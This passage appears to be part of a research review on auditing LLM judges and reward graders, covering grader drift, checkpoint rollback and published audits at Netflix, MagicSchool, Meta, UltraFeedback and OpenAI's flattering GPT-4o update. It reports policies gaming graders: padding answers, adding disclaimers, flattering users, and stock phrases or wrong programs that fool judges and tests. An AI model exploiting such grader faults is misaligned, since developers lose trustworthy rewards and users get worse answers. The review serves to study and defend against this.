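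The methods that reduced error most at first weren't the most reliable after the change. With Gemma 4 as the judge, a rewritten rubric had 59% less error than the original prompt before the change and 11% more after it. A method that only changed the worked examples in the prompt had 40% less error both times. In training, a prompt tuned closely to the policy's current answers may likewise work poorly on its later ones.

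When the system rewrote the rubric as soon as the average error over 20 turns exceeded 0.4 points, the error over the whole run was 0.47, compared with 0.53 when it rewrote on a fixed schedule. Rewriting at the threshold meant rewriting more often. Kleinkop and colleagues also assumed that a human rating arrived immediately after every turn, but human labels in real training are slower and scarcer.

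*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) shows that a change meant to improve a prompt can break cases that used to work. Commey tested prompts for applications instead of graders. Stricter format instructions helped models extract information, but on a task that involved citing documents, adding general rules to another prompt reduced the number of passed tests from 26 to 9 out of 30.

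A developer can look for this kind of damage by running the old and new graders on the same gold sample and counting how many mistakes the new one corrects and how many it introduces. Suppose the old grader was right on 170 of 200 answers, and the new one corrects 18 mistakes but makes 10 new ones. Agreement rises from 85% to 89%, but a split at least as uneven as 18 to 10 would happen by chance about 18% of the time. The 10 new mistakes are also worth reading, because if they are all bad answers that the new grader accepts for the same reason, the repair may have introduced a fault that the policy can exploit.

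The gold sample for this comparison has to be separate from the labels used to make the repair. After the repair, the developer needs to grade the anchor set again and record a new baseline, because otherwise the deliberate change will set off the anchor alarm.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Repairing the grader doesn't undo what the policy has already learned. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compares ways of continuing after a repair. The researchers trained a 410-million-parameter policy in four rounds. In each round they collected preferences on the latest policy's answers, trained a new reward model and trained the policy against it. A seven-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences in place of human labellers.

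The most reliable method was to start again from the original policy in every round. Policies that continued from the previous round often stayed over-optimized, even though the new reward model had learned from their latest answers. On average, their scores from the stand-in never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, partly because they no longer produced varied answers. Mixing the weights of the latest policy with those of an earlier one improved scores steadily on average but didn't fix the worst cases.

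Ye and Benton's policies continued from the latest checkpoint after each update, and some recovered the full performance gap. This may have worked because their fine-tuned graders stayed reliable enough between updates to prevent severe over-optimization. Returning to an earlier checkpoint is therefore most important when a check comes late. With a check every 50 steps, a developer can return to the last checkpoint that passed and lose little training. But the policy will probably go wrong again if it then trains against the same grader.

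Labels from earlier rounds remain useful in later ones. Wolf and colleagues got the best results by training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds, although this also gave it more data than the latest round alone. Even so, the gains had become small after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four.

Ye and Benton found that labels from late in training were especially useful for training a new policy from the beginning. New policies recovered the full performance gap when trained with the graders from the second and third rounds, but not with the grader from the first round, which had learned only from the original policy's answers. A developer who abandons an over-optimized policy should therefore keep the expert's labels on its answers, because they help the next grader recognize the same mistakes.

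## How often have audits of real graders found systematic errors?

Nobody has published a general rate at which audits find systematic errors. The public evidence is a survey that counts how many researchers check their graders against people, one-off checks in research papers, a few detailed accounts from companies, and two well-known failures in training feedback. Most of the audited graders evaluate or filter a model's outputs rather than train it, so the audits provide only indirect evidence about graders used in post-training.

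### How many researchers check their graders

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed six years of papers from four language technology conferences. Of 3,334 papers on generating text, 679 used an LLM judge, and 254 of those (37.4%) compared its verdicts with human judgments. By 2025, 46% of the papers used LLM judges, more than used human evaluation, but only 16% of the papers compared the two. Over the whole period, another 179 papers used both an LLM judge and human raters without comparing them, although in about three quarters of these papers both had rated at least one of the same qualities. Language models extracted this information. When people read 90 of the papers, they agreed with the models 88.9% of the time on whether a paper compared an LLM judge with human raters.

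The survey counts how often judges were checked, not how often they failed, but it does show where they tend to be weak. In 70 papers that people read closely, judges' ratings of overall quality correlated fairly well with human ratings, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower. Low correlations can come from random error or from disagreement among the human raters, so they don't prove that the judges were biased. But they suggest that developers shouldn't assume a judge validated on overall quality can also apply the separate criteria of a rubric.

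Papers that do check their judges use different standards. Four benchmarks from 2026 show the range:

- *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, compared its judge with people on 300 answers. The judge was right on 92.67%, which the paper treats as reliable.
- *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) asked whether its judges agreed with five experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. On one measure, the judge's kappa was 0.82, and the kappas between pairs of experts ran from 0.82 to 0.91, so the judge just passed.
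- *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect research ethics, had three people label 1,000 responses. Its two judges agreed with the majority least often on prompts that the benchmark calls "covert", on which people also agreed least with one another.
- *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) had a person recheck 521 details of AI-written citations. The judge agreed on 80.4%, with a kappa of 0.67, just below the paper's threshold of 0.70.

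The citation study is the only one of the four to trace most of its judge's errors to systematic causes. The judge was too strict about related types of publication, which the person counted as partial matches. It also disagreed with the person about papers that have different identifiers for their preprint and published versions. These errors hardly affected the benchmark's results because simple text matching settled 94.1% of the details without the judge.

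Whether a judge passes can depend on the standard. The hypothetical grader with 93% agreement and a kappa of 0.5 would have slightly higher raw agreement than the judge in *AMA-Bench*, but it would fall well short of the citation study's threshold.

Some papers also compare judges with one another, which is weaker evidence because judges can share biases. The two judges in *SciIntBench* gave the same verdict on 96.3% of about 20,500 responses, while pairs of human annotators agreed on 90.5% to 93.2% of the smaller sample. The higher agreement could mean that the judges are more consistent than people or that they share some mistakes. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading judges had such similar errors that their votes were equivalent to only about two independent ones.

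### Netflix's weekly audit

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026), from Netflix, is the most detailed public account of a repeated audit. It describes judges that check short AI-written messages telling viewers why a film or show might suit them. A typical message compares a recommended romance with one the viewer has already watched.

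Three judges each apply one pass-or-fail criterion. If a message fails, the model that wrote it receives the judge's reason and can revise the message up to three times. The system drops messages that still fail. In a five-week test on the Netflix mobile app, it checked hundreds of thousands of messages a week.

#### The sample and the alert rule

Each week, the team drew about 300 messages, stratified by whether the system had served them without revision, served them after revision or dropped them. The sample favoured titles new to the catalogue, where the team expected drift to appear first. The proportions stayed the same each week, so the results were comparable. At least three trained people rated each message, and the majority verdict became the gold label.

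The team then scored the judge and every individual rater against the majority on three measures:

- the share of bad messages rejected (specificity)
- the share of good messages passed (sensitivity)
- the share of bad messages that the judge rejected for the same reason as people

An alert went off if, on any measure,

judge's score < average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

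Suppose three raters reject 94%, 90% and 86% of the bad messages. Their average is 90% and the standard deviation is 4 points, so the judge must reject at least 82%. If the raters instead reject 98%, 90% and 82%, the average is the same but the standard deviation is 8 points, so the judge must reject only 74%.

The rule is meant to loosen when a week's messages are hard for people too. But it also loosens if one rater is careless, and a standard deviation based on three people is a very rough estimate. Each rater's own verdict also counts towards the majority, which gives the raters a small advantage over the judge and biases the rule in the other direction.

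#### Results

The judge never triggered an alert in the five weeks, either on the full samples or on new titles alone. It therefore stayed close to the raters by this rule, but Kong and colleagues don't give the weekly scores, so the result doesn't show how many bad messages reached viewers.

The people reading the samples repeatedly found faults that the scores didn't show. Whether some messages were acceptable depended on how confidently the model had phrased them. Some compared two stand-up specials that had similar catalogue labels but came from very different cultural settings. Others met every criterion but still read as confusing or odd.

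Some of these faults might not show up in the scores, because the raters and the judges worked from the same guidelines. If the guidelines don't mention odd phrasing, both a rater who follows them and a good judge will pass an oddly phrased message. When a pattern recurred, Netflix's writing experts revised the guidelines and the team retuned the judges to match.

Repeating the audit also made rare faults easier to find. A fault that affects one message in 500 has a 45% chance of appearing in a random sample of 300, and a 95% chance of appearing at least once across five such samples. Someone still has to recognize the fault, and may not see a pattern in a single example.

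Netflix used its judges to filter and revise messages, and mentions training a model against them only as future work. Revising rejected messages still selects slightly for ones that the judges wrongly accept. If a judge accepts 10% of bad messages and its mistakes are independent, a weak model that writes up to four bad versions in a row will get one accepted 34% of the time. Netflix sampled the revised messages separately, which is a good way to check for this. Reinforcement learning selects for a judge's mistakes much more strongly, so five weeks without problems at Netflix are little evidence of how long the same judges would stay accurate in training.

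### MagicSchool's false alarms

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses LLM judges to flag problems such as unsafe advice, excessive praise and factual errors for human analysts to review. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that wrong verdicts had come to dominate the review queue. In one incident, a supplier's upgrade to the underlying model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the answers had not become worse.

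The team tested 21 judges on 2,482 synthetic cases. The original judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were right. The team then made three changes:

- It rewrote many of the rubrics so that only clear or pervasive problems counted.
- It chose a suitable model for each judge.
- It ran most judges several times and raised a flag only if every run failed the answer.

The new versions raised 88 flags, of which 43 were correct. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, therefore rose from 0.6% to 48.9%.

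MagicSchool calls a wrong flag a false positive because its judges are meant to find problems. In training, the same mistake is called a false negative, because the grader has rejected a good answer. MagicSchool's improvement therefore concerns the kind of mistake that usually does less harm in training.

The judges were also more accurate on a typical answer than a precision of 0.6% suggests. The 21 judges gave 52,122 verdicts on the benchmark, and about 7.6% were wrong flags. Real problems were so rare that these wrong flags far outnumbered them. After the changes, about 0.09% of verdicts were wrong flags.

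Some of the original errors were clearly systematic. The judge for excessive praise failed any answer with three or more phrases of strong praise close together, so it flagged warm replies that also gave students specific corrections. A policy trained against that judge might have learned to stop encouraging students. The original judge for shallow answers flagged 54.7% of all cases, and its revised version flagged 0.12%.

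The gain is hard to measure exactly for several reasons. The team used the same benchmark to choose the new settings and to report the results. It checked the original flags with a mix of fixed rules and human review, but people checked every flag from the new versions. The 43 correct flags imply that the original judges missed at least 19 real problems, or that the first check wrongly dismissed some.

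Nobody labelled the cases that the judges passed, so the study doesn't show how many problems they missed. As a safeguard, the team built 570 synthetic cases with severe, unmistakable faults. Language models generated many of the candidates, and people reviewed every case the team kept. The new judges caught all of them. They may miss more of the milder faults, especially because a panel fails an answer only if every run fails it. If a judge catches a mild fault 80% of the time and its runs are independent, a panel of five runs will catch it only 33% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues consider this acceptable for a queue that analysts review later, but not for a system that must block harmful messages immediately. The rule would also be a poor choice for training, where the policy could learn to produce the faults that the panel accepts.

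Separately, MagicSchool's judges failed 140,000 outputs over six months, and a second LLM found no problem in 94% of them. This figure needs more caution because it measures how often two AI models disagreed, and people might have sided with the first judge in some of those cases.

### Meta's test against expert writing

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested judges on a task where they might be used to supply training rewards. The researchers removed one section from each of a set of well-regarded papers and had a model write a replacement of similar length. A judge then compared the replacement with the original in both orders, so that position couldn't decide the result. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as writer and as judge.

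The judges preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing. When the judge scored each section against a rubric that an AI model had written for it, the AI-written section won every time.

The rubrics listed the paper's claims, methods and results, and rewarded sections for covering as many as possible. An expert leaves most of this out of an introduction because it belongs elsewhere in the paper. The models tended to write a condensed version of the whole paper, which satisfied the rubrics.

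But Li and colleagues assumed that the published section was the better one in every pair, without having people compare the two texts. That assumption is reasonable on average, but some of the AI-written sections may have been better, so the figures aren't exact error rates.

*on slop 1*, a LessWrong forum post, reports a much smaller test in which the author blindly compared human-written passages with AI rewrites. The author preferred the human version 90% of the time, while an LLM judge preferred it 5% of the time. One person's taste isn't conclusive, but a gap that large is hard to explain by taste alone.

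Meta's researchers then had a model revise the instructions for writing rubrics until expert sections scored higher than AI-written ones. On five papers that the model hadn't used for this, AI-written sections scored an average of 4.2 points higher before the revision, and expert sections scored an average of 2.8 points higher after it. But even with the revised rubrics, Qwen3.5-27B, a weak judge, still scored AI-written stories and encyclopedia sections above human ones.

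The researchers also trained a policy against the new rubrics. In blind comparisons, they preferred its paper sections to the untrained model's 16 times out of 18, and its stories 19 times out of 20. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news report on the work, points out that these 38 judgements were Meta's only human evidence for the improvement, and that in 18 of them the researchers were rating sections of their own papers. The comparisons were also between two AI models, so they don't test whether people prefer the original human writing.

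### Faults in training feedback

In two public cases, developers used faulty scores in training. Both times, the usual checks failed to stop the fault, and people later noticed it by reading answers.

The older case is UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored and reviewed four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. In 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, sorted the answers by score and read some of the highest-scoring ones. They found answers that GPT-4 had scored 10 but severely criticized in its written review. They identified hundreds of examples and reported a bug to the dataset's makers. Hugging Face had already used the scores to train its Zephyr model.

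GPT-4's reviews were sound in these cases, but the recorded scores were wrong, so an audit that asked people only whether they agreed with the reviews would have missed the bug. Reading the highest-scoring answers worked well because the bug had moved some of the worst answers to the top.

The other case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined with other changes, this reward had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

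The update had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for flattery. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the measured results were good. It later said it would block releases over such concerns even when the measurements looked positive.

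The faulty signal in this case came from users instead of an AI grader, so the case isn't evidence of how often AI graders fail. It does show that a reward can be harmful when combined with others, which auditing each grader separately could easily miss.

Researchers also publish good results from graders used in training, usually in papers that propose a new method. *RAR^2* (2026), which adjusts rubric rewards for how stable the judge's verdicts are, reports that its training signal agreed with human experts more than 95% of the time. Researchers have much more reason to publish a figure like that than a poor result from an ordinary grader.

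### Which kind of mistake is more common?

The survey by Gupta and Joshi shows the direction of graders' errors more clearly than it shows how common faulty graders are. Most of its evidence comes from math and programming, where researchers usually check a grader against an answer key or a larger set of tests, without collecting new human labels.

| Grader | Usual mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
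| Rules that compare an answer with a key | Rejects good answers | In one audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct |
| Unit tests for programs | Accepts bad answers | An attacker found a wrong program that passed on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified |
| LLM judges that compare an answer with a key | Accepts bad answers | Single symbols or stock opening phrases fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time and GPT-4o 14.6% |

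On average, rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct math answers but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions, where there are more ways to phrase the same answer. Their settings also matter, as four configurations of common math checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct answers written in different forms.

There are exceptions to each pattern. When a language model wrote new tests to repair weak ones, 61.9% of its tests were defective and rejected a program known to be correct. One reward model for math accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. MagicSchool's original judges also leaned heavily towards rejection, and the judge of database queries rejected most of the good ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a grader's errors depends less on its type than on what it checks and who built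 it. A developer therefore has to measure how often each grader accepts bad work and how often it rejects good work.

These figures can't show how common faulty graders are in general either. Gupta and Joshi looked for studies that measure, exploit or correct graders' errors, so they were unlikely to include a grader that nobody had reason to suspect.

### Why the published cases don't give a rate

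Here are the main cases together:

| Case | What the grader did | Gold standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | Filtered messages | At least three raters per message | No alert, but recurring faults |
| MagicSchool | Flagged problems for analysts | Human review and fixed rules | 99.4% of original flags wrong |
| Meta | Judged writing, before any training | Authorship by experts | Preferred AI text in most comparisons |
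| *on slop 1* | Chose between versions of a text | One person's preferences | Usually disagreed with the person |
| UltraFeedback | Scored answers for training | People reading top answers | Hundreds of bad answers scored 10 |
| GPT-4o | Rewarded answers in training | Testers' and users' complaints | Rewards encouraged flattery |
| Citation benchmark | Evaluated models | One annotator | Two systematic errors |
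| Memory benchmark | Evaluated models | At least two annotators per answer | Passed |
| Scientific-law benchmark | Evaluated models | Five experts | Passed |
| Research-ethics benchmark | Evaluated models | Three annotators | Agreement lowest on "covert" prompts, for people too |

Seven of the ten cases revealed a systematic fault, but the true rate could be far from 70% because dramatic failures are more likely to become public. For example, if developers ran 1,000 audits, found a serious fault in 200, and published 10% of those 200 and 2% of the other 800, the public would see 20 faulty graders and 16 sound ones. The fault rate among published audits would be 56%, compared with 20% among all audits.

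Research papers may be biased the other way, because a team whose judge fails a check can improve the prompt or change the model before publishing. If the two publication rates in the example were reversed, only 5% of the published graders would appear faulty, although the true rate would still be 20%.

The cases also define failure differently. Netflix's judge passed under the alert rule, but reviewers found faults in it. The benchmarks used raw agreement, kappa or the range of agreement among people. The number of audits also depends on how we count them, since MagicSchool could count as one audit, as 21 (one per judge) or as 52,122 (one per verdict).

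Most of the checks happened only once, on a fixed set of outputs, so a grader that passed might still have failed after a policy trained against it.

To estimate how often graders have systematic errors, someone would have to choose a set of graders in use before knowing how well they perform, audit all of them by the same standard and publish every result. Yang and colleagues come closest because they started from all the papers at four conferences, but they counted how many judges the papers' researchers had checked, not how many were faulty.

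### What developers are asked to disclose

Reporting standards could eventually make it possible to count how often audits find systematic errors, but current standards cover little about the graders used in training. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a voluntary standard for reports on whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They developed it with 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and other organizations.

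Under the standard, developers who used an AI model to grade the test should describe the model, the grading process and whether they compared the grader with people or with other AI graders. Comparing it with another AI is therefore enough, even if the two share biases. The standard is stricter for human graders, since developers should state the level of agreement. It covers graders that score a finished model, not those used to train it.

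*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026) proposes a broader set of 45 questions for anyone who uses an LLM judge, including for training. The questions cover whether the developers tested the judge's validity and reliability, whether they included hard cases, and whether they report detailed results as well as averages. They also cover how the developers plan to maintain or retire a judge that remains in use. None of the questions explicitly requests false positive and false negative rates, so a developer could answer all 45 without revealing how many bad answers the judge accepts.

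## What can an audit miss when its human labels are right?

An audit can pass a faulty grader even if every human label in it is correct. The sample may be too small to include any answers that the grader gets wrong, or it may consist of answers that the policy no longer writes. The developers may already have tuned the grader on the same labels. People and the grader may also agree on every criterion in a rubric that leaves out something important.

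### Rare errors

If a fault affects a share *q* of outputs, the chance that a random sample of *n* outputs contains no example of it is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

| Share of outputs with the fault | Chance that 300 answers contain none | Labels needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | about 300 |
| 0.3% | 41% | about 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 74% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 97% | about 30,000 |

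An audit that finds no errors in 300 answers shows only, with 95% confidence, that the grader's error rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after *n* answers without an error is roughly 3/*n*. The limit is looser for the false positive rate, which depends only on the bad answers. If 30 of the 300 answers are bad and the grader rejects them all, its false positive rate could still be nearly 10%.

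Faults this rare can still spread during training, because a fault that affects 0.1% of outputs appears about four times in a round of 4,096 answers.

A judge can agree with human labels on nearly all responses and still miss the rare errors in the sample. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of risk prediction, an LLM judge decided whether descriptions in models' responses were faithful. It matched the researchers' labels on 102 of 105 responses, or 97%. But it called every response faithful, so it missed all three inaccurate ones, and its kappa was zero. Three inaccurate responses are also too few to show how poor the judge is, since a judge that catches 63% of inaccuracies would miss all three 5% of the time.

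Sampling more heavily from answers where a fault is likely takes fewer labels than collecting thousands at random. Suppose a fault affects 0.1% of all answers but occurs only in those about drug doses, which make up 5% of the total. The fault then affects 2% of dose answers, so a random sample of 150 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one example. This works only for faults that someone already suspects. To find other faults, a developer can read every disagreement between the grader and the human labels and combine the results of successive audits, as Netflix could with its weekly samples.

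### Changes too small to detect

Suppose a grader's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, and people label 100 random answers before the change and another 100 after it. A standard significance test at the 5% level would detect the increase only about 27% of the time. Even if the samples matched the true rates exactly, with 5 errors in the first and 10 in the second, a difference that large would occur about 18% of the time with an unchanged error rate, so the developer would probably conclude that the grader had not changed.

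Using 200 labels at each date raises the chance of detection to nearly 50%, and reaching 80% takes about 435 at each date. A developer who can't collect that many should at least report the margin of error. If 100 labels at each date show 5 errors and then 10, the estimated rise in the error rate is 5 points, with a margin of about ±7. Summarizing that result as "no significant change" would be misleading, because the true change could be anywhere from a small drop to a rise of about 12 points.

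The developer can also accept more false alarms. If it acts on any rise that chance alone would produce less than 20% of the time, it will detect the doubling about 69% of the time with 100 labels at each date. When nothing has changed, one check in five will raise a false alarm. That may be worthwhile in training, where over-optimization can be hard to reverse.

Slow changes are even harder to detect. If the error rate rises by one percentage point between audits, comparing each audit with the previous one detects a given increase only about 5% of the time. Comparing each new audit with the first one makes the change easier to detect as the increases add up.

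### Answers the policy no longer writes

*AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge at Meta that lost most of its accuracy when the answers it graded changed. An AI agent proposes edits to make code run faster, and the judge helps decide which ones people should review. The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with whether each edit was later merged or abandoned. These outcomes are a rough substitute for expert labels, because people sometimes abandon good code.

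The judge's original prompt had worked well on edits from an earlier version of the agent's workflow. After the workflow changed, the team retuned the prompt. The table shows the agreement of both prompts with the outcomes, measured by Scott's pi, which corrects for chance in much the same way as kappa:

| Prompt | 16 older edits | 43 current edits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Retuned | −0.02 | 0.38 |

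An audit using only the older edits would have ranked the two prompts in the wrong order. The older edits were also of a different kind, since three workflows produced 12 of the 16 older edits but only 3 of the 17 current edits in the test set.

The samples are small. The original prompt was right on 12 of the 16 older edits and 23 of the 43 current ones, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. The team chose the retuned prompt using 26 of the 43 current edits. On the other 17, agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.51, but the 95% interval for the improvement runs from 0.00 to 0.74. The results still fit what we would expect. A policy in training can also change its answers much faster than a software team changes its workflow. In Wang's math experiments, for example, false positive rates rose steeply within 150 steps although the judges stayed the same.

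Labels on another model's answers have the same weakness. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their two training graders with medical and scientific experts, who had labelled about 3,200 criteria in each field on answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. On macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for passes and fails, the weak grader scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and the strong one scored 80.2 and 80.1. It would have been hard to predict from these gaps of four to six points that the weak grader would wrongly give credit about seven times as many times in training. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but a developer who saw only the expert audit could reasonably have chosen the weak grader because it was cheaper.

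The remedy is to label fresh answers from the current policy and record which checkpoint each audit describes. When a newer version of one model came out during the risk-prediction study, the researchers labelled 21 of its responses and checked the judge again, but a sample that small can reveal only a large change. Even if the judge had been right on all 21, its error rate on the new model's responses could have been as high as 13%.

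### Gold labels used more than once

Tuning a grader's prompt on a gold set makes the grader look better on that set than it is on new answers. Part of the reason is luck. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on 200 gold answers, and all 20 have a true accuracy of 85%. If their mistakes are independent, the best prompt will score about 90% on the gold set on average. The inflation is smaller when the prompts share mistakes, as they usually do, but it grows when the developer edits a prompt to fix the grader's mistakes on particular gold answers, because those edits may not help with any other answer.

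Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, measured this with human labels that they made themselves. They had language models turn short lists of facts into sentences, and LLM judges scored from 1 to 5 how faithful the sentences were to the facts. The researchers tuned the judges' prompt on 540 labelled sentences, using DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, and kept another 108 for a final check. The table shows agreement measured by weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences in score more than small ones:

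| Judge | 540 sentences used for tuning | 108 held-out sentences |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

All five judges used the same prompt, but DeepSeek was the only one whose mistakes had shaped it and the only one whose agreement fell much. The other results suggest that changes of about 0.05 can happen by chance on a sample of this size, so DeepSeek's drop of 0.2 is probably real.

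The choice of judge affected the study's conclusion. Kochelka and colleagues wanted to know whether models are less faithful to facts they have reason to doubt, so they made some of the facts false, such as a date of 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain, which took place in 1620. The false facts lowered faithfulness by 0.18 points in DeepSeek's scores but by only 0.05 in Kimi's. Kimi was also biased, as it scored every group of sentences higher than people did, by 0.35 points for true facts but only 0.16 for false ones. That difference of 0.19 is larger than the effect the researchers wanted to measure, although Kimi's overall agreement with people was good and held steady. An auditor has to compare the grader with people separately for each kind of input to find a bias like this.

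#### Keeping a held-out set honest

A held-out set also becomes less reliable if the developer keeps consulting it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that standard corrections for multiple tests assume the tests were chosen in advance, so they don't apply when each new attempt depends on earlier results.

A held-out set can provably stay reliable over many uses if each use reveals very little about it. In one method, an algorithm compares the scores on the tuning set and the held-out set. If they are close, it reports only that they are close. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. In another method, the algorithm gives only yes-or-no answers, such as whether accuracy is above a chosen level.

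The second method limits how many final prompts a developer can reach. Ten yes-or-no answers can come out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so they can lead to at most 1,024 different final prompts. A grader with a true accuracy of 85% has less than a one-in-a-million chance of scoring 95% or more on 300 new answers. Multiplying that by 1,024 keeps the chance that the final prompt is overrated that badly below about 0.1%, even after ten yes-or-no answers. The guarantee is much weaker for smaller errors. A single grader with 85% accuracy has a little under a 1% chance of scoring 90% or more, and multiplying that by 1,024 leaves no guarantee. With a few hundred gold labels, it is safer to use the held-out set once and then replace it.

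In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer a method for developers who still have several good prompts when tuning ends. They studied prompts that answer benchmark questions, but the same problem arises with grading prompts. The developer freezes the shortlist, then repeatedly splits a set of fresh items at random into two parts. For each split, the developer uses one part to set each prompt's weight and the other to measure how well the weighted selection performs. The average over all the splits estimates how well the selection rule works on new items. In their tests on MMLU-Pro, reporting the winning prompt's own score could overstate performance and change which option a developer would choose.

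A simpler remedy is to split the labels into three sets before tuning. In a separate experiment on code with hidden tests, Shahidi and colleagues used 127 tasks to rewrite the prompt, 85 to choose the best version, and another 85 to report its accuracy.

### Benchmarks with equal numbers of good and bad answers

Many benchmarks contain about as many bad answers as good ones, which makes it easier to measure how a grader handles each kind. A policy's answers are rarely so balanced. Suppose a grader passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones:

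| Share of answers that are good | Agreement with people | Share of passed answers that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 4% |
| 50% | 80% | 25% |
| 10% | 72% | 75% |

The middle row shows the results for a balanced benchmark. If the questions are hard for the policy and only a tenth of its answers are good, three quarters of the answers the grader passes are bad. The benchmark's labels and the measured agreement of 80% can both be right, but they apply to a different mix of answers from the one the policy is producing.

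The code experiment by Shahidi and colleagues shows the size of the effect in real data. The labels came from each program's hidden tests rather than from people, and 13 of the 85 final tasks were failures. After tuning, the judge caught 64% of the failures and passed 95% of the good code. On this natural mix of passes and failures, 68% of its rejections were correct, but with the same two rates and equal numbers of good and bad programs, 93% would be. The researchers left 120 surplus passes out of the set they used for rewriting the prompt, which raised its share of failures from about 15% to about 30%. They kept the natural mix in the sets they used to choose the final version and report its results.

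A developer who has only a balanced benchmark can measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity on it and combine them with the policy's actual share of good answers, as in the table. This assumes that the benchmark's bad answers are about as hard to recognize as the policy's. Benchmark writers often choose clear examples, which may make the result too optimistic, so a random sample of the policy's answers is better.

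### Criteria that the rubric leaves out

In an audit of a rubric grader, people usually apply the same criteria as the grader. If their labels match the grader's on every criterion, the audit shows that the grader applies the rubric correctly, but it can't show whether answers that satisfy the rubric are good.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with their strong grader, which had agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 92% of criteria before training. They compared the medical policy's answers before and after training in two ways. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

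| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. Criteria that rewarded a fact, a warning or a style of presentation carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalized errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but its results on the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any answer. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims.

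The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench didn't expose the problem either, as the policy's score on them rose from 0.21 to 0.32 after training. Judges without a rubric still rated the untrained policy higher on HealthBench questions, but by a much smaller margin (4.64 against 4.41 overall). HealthBench gives more weight to avoiding errors, but the policy hadn't trained on its rubrics, so this comparison doesn't prove that training on more balanced rubrics would have prevented the decline.

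These judges were all AI models, and their instructions may have influenced the result. The researchers told them to rate conciseness and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer list with several mistakes. Human judges might have minded the length less. Each setting also had only one training run.

#### Missing criteria or bad arithmetic?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead attributes the same kind of decline to the way graders add up the criteria, which lets a policy make up for missing the most important criterion by satisfying several easy ones.

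The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and scored it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an AI judge. The model's score on detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate physician-written criteria for whether an answer gets the main decision right. The trained model answered the prompt "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that prompt, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long answer.

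The proposed remedy sorts the criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer satisfies everything in it:

score = total weight of fully satisfied groups / total weight of all groups

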